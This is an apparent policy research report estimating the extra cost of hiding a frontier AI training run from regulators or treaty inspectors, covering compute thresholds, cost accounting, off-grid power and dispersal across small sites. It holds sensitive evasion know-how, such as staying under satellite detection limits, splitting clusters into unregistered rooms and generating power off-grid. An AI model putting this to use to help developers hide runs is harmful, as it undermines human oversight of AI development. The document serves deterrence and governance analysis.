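# The Extra Cost of Training AI in Secret, and When It Deters

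## Covert and declared training runs, and what a run costs

A training run turns an untrained AI model into a working one. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds the model text, images or other data on thousands of specialised chips, while a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions are good. Models have become more capable largely because developers have used more computation to train them, so regulators use the amount of computation as a rough guide to how capable, and how dangerous, a new model may be. The European Union and California now impose legal duties on developers of the models that take the most computation to train. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would monitor or ban large runs.

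Under any such rule, a developer can try to train in secret. This costs more than training openly, because the developer may need off-grid electricity, chips from outside the normal market, and many small sites instead of one large one. Whether a rule deters secret training depends partly on that extra cost, and partly on what the developer could gain from the hidden model and lose if someone finds it.

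A declared training run is one that the developer reports to the authority or treaty partner entitled to know of it. A covert training run is one that the developer is required to report but hides. A firm that quietly trains a small model is not conducting a covert run if no rule covers models of that size, and the same run can be covert under EU rules but not under California's. The cost premium is the extra cost of a covert run over a declared run that yields an equally good model, as a percentage of the declared run's cost and excluding any penalty. If the declared run costs $100 million and the covert run costs $150 million, the premium is 50%. Where a treaty bans runs of a given size, no declared run would be lawful, so the premium is measured against what the same run would have cost in the open.

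Regulators and treaty drafters measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations its chips perform. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Chips can do the same calculation faster at lower numerical precision, so a careful rule has to define how to count operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the total by switching to lower precision.

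Computing capacity is measured as a speed, usually in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need a week to perform 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), two years for 10²⁴ and two centuries for 10²⁶, though chips in practice run well below full speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power the company has disclosed for its data centres.

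### What developers must declare

A reporting threshold is the amount of computation or hardware above which a developer must declare a run or a cluster (a group of chips that work together). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the thresholds in law and tests whether a developer could get round them. The table compares the laws with the draft treaty.

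| Rule | Status | Threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency, incident reports, no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Lapsed in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | A report to the government, with an account of cybersecurity and risk management |
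| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10²² FLOP | A report before the run starts, and approval by inspectors on site |
| Same | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban |
| Same | Proposal | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and a place in a monitored facility |

Both laws require reports and safeguards, but neither forbids training a model, whatever its size. A firm that hid a run today would avoid the expense of evaluations and some unwelcome scrutiny, but it would pay the extra cost of secrecy on the whole run. California's penalties, at up to $1 million, are small compared with the cost of the run. Rahman calls the extra cost of hiding "economically unpalatable" under current rules and expects that to change if regulation becomes a real obstacle. A ban would be such an obstacle, because a developer who obeyed it would get no model, and the model's whole value would become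 a reason to hide.

Rahman gives training totals of 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and 3.8×10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both from the developers' own reports, and cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1×10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6×10²⁵ for its GPT-5. All but DeepSeek-V3 exceed the European threshold. None reaches California's, but all four would have been illegal under the draft treaty.

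Other drafts set the threshold elsewhere, from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a millionfold range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals at 10²¹ (Miotti and Wasil), 10²³ (Bilge), 10²⁴ (Trager and others) and 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying an agreement, four of which set a threshold, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. The proposals differ so much because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Their own threshold is deliberately low, partly because better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP every year, so a threshold that is safe today will soon be too high.

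A low threshold makes hiding easier, though. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into making sure monitored chips are used as permitted, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones, and they argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller data centres start to look like ordinary buildings. A lower threshold therefore reduces the premium, because hiding a few small rooms costs less than hiding a power station.

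The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a whole cluster. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task over any network. A developer who trains a single model across forty rooms of 16 chips therefore breaks the rule on clusters as well as any rule on the size of the run. But each room, taken alone, would not have to be registered, so an inspector who found one would have to prove that it belonged to a larger cluster.

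The treaty also requires a set of chips to be registered, however slow it is, if it has more fast memory than sixteen H100s, which hold 1,280 gigabytes in total. Rahman's cheapest design for a 10²⁵ FLOP run uses rooms of sixteen Nvidia GH200 chips. Each room is within the speed limit but holds 2,304 gigabytes, so it would have to be registered. For this reason, Rahman recommends limits on memory as well as speed. Like Scher and colleagues, Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

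### What a declared run costs

A developer who trains in the open pays for hardware, electricity and staff. Hardware includes the chips, the servers and network around them, and the building that houses and cools them. Staff are the researchers and engineers who design the model, run the experiments and keep the machines going.

The standard breakdown comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff (including equity) 29–49% and electricity 2–6%. For the final training run alone, excluding staff, chips averaged 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. The estimates exclude data-centre buildings for lack of data. The shares are historical,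 since the models date from 2020 to 2023, when a leading run cost tens of millions of dollars.

Because chips outlast a training run, Cottier and colleagues count only the value the chips lose during the run, at a rate of about 28% a year. This choice matters for any comparison with a hidden run. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, but by this method the run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity.

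Newer figures come from Epoch AI, which extracted spending from the stock-market listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million on the same items in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up 25% of the combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both percentages are a little high as shares of a training budget, since the staff figures include everyone on the payroll.

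Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a share sale, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) says the computing total combines chips, data centres and power, so electricity does not appear separately.

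Anthropic's operating costs equal its revenue plus its operating loss, and the share left after computing is an upper limit on the share spent on staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so costs were about $17 billion, of which computing took 53%. For 2025 it gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, so costs were $12.65 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for computing that year, or 58% of costs. The remaining 42–47% has to cover staff, marketing and the commissions of the cloud companies that resell Claude.

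The true staff share is probably much lower. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the same blogger's reading of the filing. Cottier and colleagues assumed median pay of $330,000 a year for research staff, including shares. If every Anthropic employee cost that much, six months of staff would cost about $0.9 billion. That is 13% of the total when added to the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. For staff to reach 30% of the total, the average cost per employee, including recruiters and salespeople, would have to be about $960,000 a year. That is possible with stock grants at a fast-growing company, but it looks like an upper bound. At the largest developers, hardware now seems to take a bigger share of the budget than it did for GPT-4.

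### The final run and the experiments before it

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated the final runs' share of spending on research computing. They matched the research spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed to the models each company released about a quarter later, and converted those models' training totals into dollars. The final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research computing, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

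Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only guess; without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that all the computing behind a model comes to between 1.2 and 4 times its final run. Their estimate covers the work leading to one particular model, whereas Denain and Wu divide by everything a company spends on research computing, including basic research and failed projects.

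The extra cost of secrecy depends on how much of its computing a developer has to hide. If hiding raised computing costs by 70%, then at OpenAI's 2024 spending, hiding only the final training runs would add $350 million, or 7% of the year's research computing costs. Hiding all research computing would add $3.5 billion.

Which case applies depends on the rules. Few experiments come close to 10²⁵ FLOP, so under the EU and California laws a developer could run its experiments openly in an ordinary data centre and hide only the final run. The draft treaty is much stricter. It counts fine-tuning and large searches over training settings as training runs, its reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is what sixteen chips can do in a week, and it restricts research on better training methods. Under the treaty, a developer would have to hide most serious experiments as well as the final run.

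Two things reduce this burden for the evader. First, many experiments fit in a single unregistered room, so slow connections between sites don't affect them. Second, Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn what is worth trying from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models, and so skip much of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits that account but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence for it is thin. The reasoning still seems sound for developers who copy, and a state that wanted one good model rather than a place at the frontier could budget for far fewer experiments than OpenAI.

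### The cost premium

The reference case is a declared run that costs $1 billion, with $600 million for hardware, $100 million for electricity and $300 million for staff. This split is illustrative, but the total is realistic. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and electricity cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027.

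Denain and Wu's conversion from FLOP to dollars gives an estimate of the size of such a run. They divide the FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, convert the resulting chip-seconds to chip-hours, and multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in the main phase of training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the midpoints, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million, and the extremes give $120 million and $560 million. The $700 million for hardware and electricity in the reference run therefore pays for about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, above every threshold now in law. That would keep 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, busy for a little over four months.

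The run takes about 310 million chip-hours. At one kilowatt per chip, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, and an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $25 million, not the $100 million implied by the split. The split's 0.1 share for electricity therefore overstates how much hidden power can add to the bill, and its 0.3 share for staff is probably too high for the biggest firms. A second split, with 0.80 for hardware, 0.05 for electricity and 0.15 for staff, is closer to the newest evidence and serves as a check.

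Now let the developer hide the run. Write k, e and l for the shares of hardware, electricity and staff in the declared cost, so that the three add up to 1. Secrecy multiplies the price of each by a factor: a for hardware, b for electricity, c for staff. A factor of 1 means no change. Two more quantities describe how much extra hardware time the covert run needs. Training efficiency, η (the Greek letter eta), is the computation that a single cluster would have needed, divided by the computation that the dispersed sites used. Relative utilisation, u, compares the share of the time that paid-for chips spend on useful work in the covert run with the same share in the declared one. Then:

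Cost ratio = k·a/(u·η) + e·b/η + l·c

Cost premium = cost ratio − 1

In the hardware term, an η of 0.5 means the sites must do twice the computation and so need twice the chip-hours. A u of 0.8 means the developer pays for 1.25 hours of chip time per useful hour, because idle chips lose value too. The electricity cost is divided by η alone, assuming for simplicity that idle chips draw little power. Staff costs are not divided by either factor. If a hidden run needs more people, or needs them for longer, the extra cost goes into c.

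With every factor at 1, hardware contributes 0.6 to the ratio, electricity 0.1 and staff 0.3, so the ratio is 1 and the premium is zero. Doubling the price of electricity raises its term from 0.1 to 0.2, which makes the premium 10%, or $100 million on the reference run. Halving training efficiency instead raises hardware to 1.2 and electricity to 0.2, while staff stays at 0.3. The ratio is then 1.7 and the premium is 70%, or $700 million.

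| One change at a time | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles (b = 2) | 10% | 5% |
| Staff cost rises by a fifth (c = 1.2) | 6% | 3% |
| Hardware price rises by a quarter (a = 1.25) | 15% | 20% |
| Chips do 80% as much useful work (u = 0.8) | 15% | 20% |
| Training efficiency halves (η = 0.5) | 70% | 85% |

The two splits give somewhat different figures but the same order of importance. Under either, anything that affects the chips matters a lot, while electricity matters little, even at twice the price. A rule that raised the price of hidden power would add almost nothing to the cost of hiding unless it stopped the developer from finding power at all.

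The changes also compound. A 25% rise in hardware prices alone adds 15% to the cost and halving η alone adds 70%, but together they give 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2, a premium of 100%, because the developer buys twice as much of the more expensive hardware. The premium rises faster as η falls. At the reference shares, an η of 0.8 adds 17.5%, 0.5 adds 70% and 0.25 adds 210%. Rahman's estimates for different sizes and layouts of run range from about 0.8 down to 0.15, so the premium depends mainly on η. Rahman also reports a separate discount for models that are too small for the computation spent on them, which belongs inside η because the premium compares equally good models.

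The hardware term assumes, as Cottier and colleagues' accounting does, that the chips do other work after the run ends, which may not be true. It is true for a developer who trains one hidden model after another, or who uses the same chips to run the finished model. But a developer who has to abandon the chips must count their whole purchase price as a cost of that single run. How much this adds depends on the length of the run. At a depreciation rate of 28% a year, chips lose about 8% of their value in three months, so abandoning them after a three-month run raises the hardware cost to more than twelve times the normal amount. Over two years, the longest run that Rahman allows for, the chips lose about half their value anyway, so abandoning them only about doubles the hardware cost. Rahman's headline figures, such as $31 million of hardware for a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run, are not directly comparable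 with the cost of a declared run, because they are purchase prices and a developer who keeps the chips still owns something at the end.

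## The cost of generating power off the grid

Electricity is the smallest of the three costs of a declared run, but secrecy can raise it. A site with 100,000 AI chips draws as much power as a town, and utilities keep records of what they deliver. To keep the site out of those records, a developer has to generate its own electricity, which usually costs more than buying it. There is good evidence on how much more, because many AI companies now build power plants for publicly announced data centres, and banks, engineers and market analysts have priced the generating equipment.

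Off-grid power comes from generators at a site that has no connection to the public grid. Behind-the-meter power is a wider category that covers any electricity generated on the site's side of the utility meter, whether or not the site can also draw on the grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, warn that the industry uses the two terms interchangeably. The difference affects the cost because a site with a grid connection can draw on the grid when a generator fails, while an off-grid site has to buy spare generators.

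### Levelised cost, item by item

Levelised cost is the lifetime cost of a power source divided by the electricity it delivers, in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). One MWh runs about a thousand AI chips for an hour, cooling included. The US Energy Information Administration gives the standard formula in EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026):

Levelised cost = (fixed charge factor × capital cost + fixed maintenance) ÷ generating hours + variable maintenance + fuel − tax credits

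The fixed charge factor is the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to repay lenders and investors by the end of a chosen period. At an illustrative 8% interest rate, and ignoring taxes, the factor is about 9% a year over 30 years, the period that EIA uses, but 15% over ten years and 25% over five.

Gas engines are a convenient example because developers can buy them quickly and in small units. The inputs here lie within the ranges in Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), a Dutch bank's study of private power for American data centres. The engines cost $1,800 per kilowatt, which comes to $268 a year over ten years. A site whose average demand is 85% of its peak uses 7.4 MWh a year for each kilowatt of peak demand, so the engines add $36 to each MWh. An engine burns 8.5 million British thermal units (BTU, the unit used to price gas in America) per MWh. At $4.25 per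 million BTU, fuel adds another $36. Maintenance adds $12, which is an illustrative figure.

| Item | Dollars per MWh |
|---|---|
| Engines to meet peak demand | 36 |
| Fuel | 36 |
| Maintenance | 12 |
| Spare engines, half as many again | 18 |
| Equipment to smooth the load swings of training | 6 |
| Total | 108 |

The site needs spare engines because engines break down and need servicing. Rabobank assumes that developers install 40–65% more capacity than the site requires. In *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the American law firm Troutman, the investor Peter Perri puts the reliability of a single power plant at about 90%, compared with the 99.999% that data-centre operators usually want.

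A training run can manage with less than 99.999% availability, since it has no customers waiting for answers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) uses an engineering model of off-grid and grid power across the United States to estimate the value of computing lost to outages. Going from 90% to 99% availability was worth about $200 per MWh, and each further nine was worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. For solar-powered sites, the computing saved did not justify the cost of reaching 99.9% anywhere in the country.

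Buying no spare engines would still cost more than buying them. If a lone generator left the chips idle 9% of the time, hardware costs would rise by 10%, adding 6% to the cost of the previous section's reference run. The spare engines, at $18 per MWh, add about 2%.

The chips in a training run work in step, so their power demand jumps and falls together within milliseconds. On a public grid, heavy spinning generators and thousands of other customers absorb the swings, but an off-grid site has to absorb them itself. At Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines, the load fluctuated by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Such swings wear out generator shafts, and xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them. Newkirk and colleagues calculated that passing all the computing load through equipment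 that cleans up the power would add 5.9% to the levelised cost of a solar-powered site. The $6 in the table comes from applying the same percentage to gas engines.

Over five years instead of ten, the total rises from $108 to about $147. Over two years, the longest run that Rahman allows for, it is about $266. Any single figure for the cost of off-grid power therefore depends on a guess about how long the site will need the power.

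### Five ways to make the power

A combined-cycle gas plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a second, steam-powered one. It is the most fuel-efficient type of gas plant, but it is large and slow to build. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) estimates that power from one would cost $61 per MWh over 20 years for a hypothetical 627-megawatt data centre in West Texas. The investment bank Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) gives a range of $51–129, and about $107 at the prices builders now quote for plants that will open after 2028. PV Tech (2026) reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research company, put the cost at $102 for 2025.

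A later study, Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026), shows that the cost of power depends heavily on how long a plant is used. It divides all the money spent on a plant up to a given year by all the electricity delivered by then. By this measure, power from a combined-cycle plant costs $101 per MWh after five years and about $55 after fifteen. But plants take three to seven years from order to operation, so a developer who started now might wait until the 2030s.

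Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity, usually in units of 25 to 50 megawatts. Delivery takes one to two years, and Rabobank puts their cost at $106 per MWh after five years. Newkirk and colleagues estimated a much higher $250–300 per MWh by modelling small plants of 10–20 megawatts in eastern Colorado. Part of the gap is due to fuel. They assumed gas at $7.70 per million BTU, and each extra dollar on the gas price adds about $11.60 per MWh in their model, so gas at $4.25 would lower their estimate by about $40. Most of the rest is due to the plants' small size, since under their scaling rule a plant a tenth of the size costs more than twice as much per kilowatt. They also include diesel backup for the whole site.

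The high cost of small plants matters especially for hidden sites, because satellites reliably find large plants. But $250–300 is probably too high for a small site, because the model includes only turbines and leaves out reciprocating engines, which work like truck engines and come in units of about 2.5 megawatts and up. Engines can be economical in small plants, although a small site may have to pay more for gas. At $7.70 per million BTU, power from the engine site in the table would cost about $139 per MWh.

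Rabobank prices engines at $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, with delivery in one to two years. Its later study puts their cost at $107 per MWh after five years. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) uses $125 per MWh, with high capital costs. Engines wear out faster than large turbines. Rabobank finds that their cost falls to the $80s by the ninth year, then rises to about $100 in the tenth, when the fleet needs rebuilding. A covert run would rarely last that long, but at 8,000 running hours a year, a typical engine needs its first big service after about two and a half years.

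Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They can be running within 90 days of an order, and Rabobank puts their price at $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt, about twice that of engines. At $3,500 per kilowatt, with the same fuel and maintenance costs as the engine example, the formula gives about $120 per MWh without spares and $155 with 50% more units as spares. The true cost may be lower because fuel cells use somewhat less gas than engines.

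Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they have to power the site through the night and bad weather. For its West Texas data centre, S&P Global specified 2,705 megawatts of panels, 4.3 times the site's demand, and a large ten-hour battery, at a cost of $130 per MWh. The design covers the average day, so the data centre would lose power in a long cloudy spell. Newkirk and colleagues required enough equipment to meet the full load in 99% of hours and estimated $270–330 per MWh for the same region, depending on whether the site distributes direct or alternating current. Adjusting for inflation would widen the gap, because their estimate is in 2022 dollars and S&P Global's is in 2028 dollars.

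The cost of off-grid solar power depends mainly on the worst five days of the year. Newkirk and colleagues compared two places with nearly identical annual sunshine and found a cost of $210 in dry western Colorado and $610 in foggy northern California. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes a mix of 90% solar and 10% gas, so that the site needs far fewer batteries for its rare bad weeks.

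| Technology | Cost per MWh | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | $61 over 20 years (S&P Global); $101 after five years (Rabobank) | 3–7 years |
| Aeroderivative turbines | $106 after five years (Rabobank); $250–300 for small plants with expensive gas (Newkirk and colleagues) | 1–2 years |
| Reciprocating engines | $107 after five years (Rabobank); $125 (Modo Energy) | 1–2 years |
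| Fuel cells | About $120–155, calculated from the purchase price | From 90 days |
| Solar with batteries | $130 (S&P Global); $270–330 for 99% availability (Newkirk and colleagues) | About 2 years |

All of these figures are for the US, and other countries could face quite different prices, especially for batteries. Lazard reports that the cost of four-hour battery storage in the US rose from $115–254 per MWh in 2025 to $210–292 in 2026, and attributes the increase to tariffs that cut American buyers off from cheap Chinese cells.

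### From the generator to the site

The lowest figures are for electricity as it leaves the generator. A data centre also needs power at a steady voltage in every hour of the year, including when the plant is down. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compares the cost of nine on-site technologies with that of a grid whose price rises as data centres use more of it. Combined-cycle gas costs $47 per MWh at the plant, about half the grid price of $92. Once the whole site's needs are met, it costs about $114, or 24% more than the grid.

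The $114 includes standby charges, the fees a utility collects for staying ready to supply a customer that normally generates its own power. A site with no grid connection avoids these fees but has to buy spare generators, so its full cost is unlikely to be much lower.

Gas pipelines add a cost that generator prices don't include. Holbrook and colleagues mention a data-centre developer in Texas that has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, or nearly $4 million a mile. At that rate, ten miles of pipeline would add about $6 per MWh at a site with a peak demand of 131 megawatts, if the owner spread the cost over ten years. A site that small would need a narrower, cheaper pipe, but the pipe would also serve fewer chips.

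In the published comparisons below, on-site power costs between 5% and 89% more than power from the grid:

| Estimate | On-site power per MWh | Grid power per MWh | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio, combined-cycle gas, complete site | $114 | $92 | 1.24 |
| Rabobank, May 2026, gas behind the meter | $100–165 | $90–95 | 1.05–1.83 |
| Rabobank, June 2026, gas after five years | $101–107 | $86 | 1.17–1.24 |
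| Modo Energy, gas engines | $125 | $66 | 1.89 |

The table omits S&P Global's estimate of $61 per MWh because that analysis compares gas with solar power and gives no grid price. The estimate is much lower than Rabobank's, mostly because S&P Global assumes the plant will run for longer. At 8% interest, recovering S&P Global's construction cost of $2,293 per kilowatt adds about $29 to each MWh over 20 years, or $72 over five. Adding the $43 difference to $61 gives $104, close to Rabobank's $101 for a combined-cycle plant after five years.

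S&P Global's design also has no spare units. The company notes that such a plant would be down for between 2% and 9% of the year, leaving the data centre without power. Rabobank's May estimate includes spare units and assumes a ten-year life and gas at $4.00–4.50. The top of its range, $165, appears to be for a site with many spares that needs its generators for only a few years.

The price of grid power varies even more than the price of on-site power. Newkirk and colleagues use grid prices of $55 per MWh for Houston and $185 for south-eastern California, so on-site power at $114 would cost about twice as much as grid power in Houston and about 62% as much in south-eastern California. They treat both grid prices as lower bounds, because utilities often have to build new lines and substations for a large customer and recover the money from everyone's bills.

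*Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration* (2026) provides a counterexample to Curcio's conclusion that nothing beats a grid connection on cost. It compared ways to supply a Texas data centre at 2023 prices and found on-site combined-cycle gas 26.7% cheaper than the grid. Gas was very cheap that year, at $2.63 per million BTU, while wholesale electricity in Texas was expensive. Those conditions could recur, but a developer who buys generators will run them for many years, so average prices matter more. For an average year, 1.2 times the cost of grid power seems a fair central estimate for a large off-grid site. Small off-grid sites that run on engines and expensive gas would be nearer 1.5 times.

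### What off-grid power adds to a training run

Rabobank puts power at 10–15% of the lifetime cost of owning and running a data centre. Based on its price ranges, generating power on site adds about 0.5% to 12.5% to that cost. The low figure assumes that on-site power costs $100 instead of $95, or 5% more, and that power is 10% of the data centre's cost. The high figure assumes that on-site power costs $165 instead of $90, or 83% more, and that power is 15% of the data centre's cost. The data centre's cost excludes researchers, and chips and power make up 70% of the total cost of the reference run, so on-site power adds about 0.4% to 9% to the total.

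That is still too high for the reference run, which would use about 310,000 MWh. This electricity would cost $28 million at Curcio's grid price, far less than an electricity share of 0.1 implies. The table shows how much the cost of the run would increase with a share of 0.1, with the share of 0.05 that the previous section used as a check, and with electricity use of about 310,000 MWh.

| Price of off-grid power | Electricity share 0.1 | Electricity share 0.05 | From the electricity used |
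|---|---|---|---|
| $100 against $95 (Rabobank, low) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| $114 against $92 (Curcio) | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| $165 against $90 (Rabobank, high) | 8.3% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| $275 against $92 (small gas turbines) | 20% | 10% | 5.7% |

At Curcio's prices, off-grid power adds $7 million to the cost of a $1 billion run. Even the small turbines, which are probably the wrong choice, add less than $60 million. Every figure in the table assumes that the hidden run needs no more computation than the declared one.

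A developer could lose far more on the power plant itself than from any plausible difference in the price per MWh. Levelised cost spreads the price of the generators over years of use, but the reference run takes a little over four months. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips needs a power system built for 131 megawatts. At $1,800 per kilowatt, and with 50% more engines as spares, the plant costs about $350 million, roughly a third of the cost of the run. A developer who keeps using the plant, or sells it for close to what it cost, loses little of that. One who recovered only half the price would lose $175 million, or 17.5% of the cost of the run.

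In the current market, the loss from abandoning or selling off a plant would probably be small. Generators are scarce, companies rent them out as well as sell them, and buyers now pay a premium for an earlier place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues describe one turbine delivery slot that sold for 16% above the factory price, or 46% above it including all associated costs. The loss would be much larger if the shortage ended.

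### Declared sites that generate their own power

The comparison so far assumes that a declared run would buy its power from the grid, but many will not because a connection takes too long. Rabobank puts the wait for a large American site at three to seven years, while the data centre takes one to two years to build. The developers and advisers interviewed for Troutman give the queue as the main reason for going off-grid. A developer with billions of dollars of chips on order will pay more for power to avoid leaving them idle.

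Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 American data centres whose developers planned to generate power behind the meter. Their combined capacity was 56 gigawatts, about 30% of all planned data-centre capacity in the country, and developers had announced nine-tenths of those 56 gigawatts in 2025. In May 2026, Rabobank put proposed behind-the-meter generation at more than 130 gigawatts, over 80% of it gas.

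Much of this planned capacity will never be built. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts when they include only binding equipment orders, but they expect at most about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity to be running on off-grid power by the end of 2026. Rabobank estimates that data centres in the main US electricity markets had about 48 gigawatts of total capacity in 2025. It also cites an S&P Global Energy forecast that 22–32 gigawatts of on-site generation will be in place by 2030, about a quarter of the new capacity built by then.

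The off-grid sites that do exist include some of the largest in the industry. According to Holbrook and colleagues, OpenAI is about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines and 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at another Texas campus, and Anthropic's main site in the state will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. All of these sites are publicly known, and their owners need emissions permits from state regulators.

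When a declared run takes place on such a campus, off-grid power is no longer an extra cost of hiding. If the declared and covert developers both pay $107 per MWh for engine power, the factor b in the cost formula, which is the price of the hidden run's electricity relative to the declared run's, is 1, and power adds no premium. Any remaining difference comes from scale, because the declared site can use machines that are too big for a small hidden one. If the covert site pays $139 because its gas is expensive, while the declared developer pays $107, b is 1.3.

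Modo Energy calculated how much more declared developers pay when they generate their own power. It costs them $125 per MWh, against $66 from the grid, and the difference comes to 2–6% of revenue for developers earning $9 million to $25 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity. Because this is a share of revenue, it can't be compared directly with the cost premium of a training run. For the electricity used by the reference run, the same gap of $59 per MWh adds $18 million, or 1.8% of the run's cost. Firms already pay this openly to start sooner, and it seems very unlikely to stop a firm with a strong reason to hide.

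The cost advantage of declaring returns over time. According to Rabobank, most sites with their own generators rely on them until the grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup. After that, the declared developer pays the grid price, about $86 per MWh on average, while a site that has to stay off the grid keeps paying about $100. A developer who trains one hidden model after another would therefore pay little or no power premium in the first years, but b would be roughly 1.2 later.

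Some covert runs don't need off-grid power. The thresholds in European and Californian law are based on computation, not electricity use, so a firm that misreports a run in an ordinary data centre pays the usual price for power. A state hiding a run from a treaty partner can use its own grid if it controls the utility and its records. Off-grid power adds to the cost of hiding a run only where someone entitled to see the electricity records checks them for unexplained demand. At a large site, the added cost is then perhaps 1–2% of the cost of the run.

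## The cost of many small sites instead of one large one

An off-grid power plant keeps a site out of the utility's records, but satellites still reliably detect any facility that draws more than 10 megawatts. The reference run's 100,000 chips need about 131 megawatts at peak, so keeping every site under 10 megawatts would require at least fourteen sites.

Fourteen sites cost more than one campus because each needs its own building, cooling, technicians, guards and spare parts, and because a fault at one site can leave the chips at the others idle. The idle chips are likely to cost more than the extra buildings, equipment and staff combined.

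### Buildings and cooling

Published surveys of data center costs compare cities and countries far more often than site sizes. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) finds that construction costs $8.5 million per megawatt in the UK and $6.7 million in Spain. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, citing a guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports costs of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt across the US and Canada, excluding chips. A developer who chose sites for secrecy rather than price could easily incur more extra cost from their location than from their small size.

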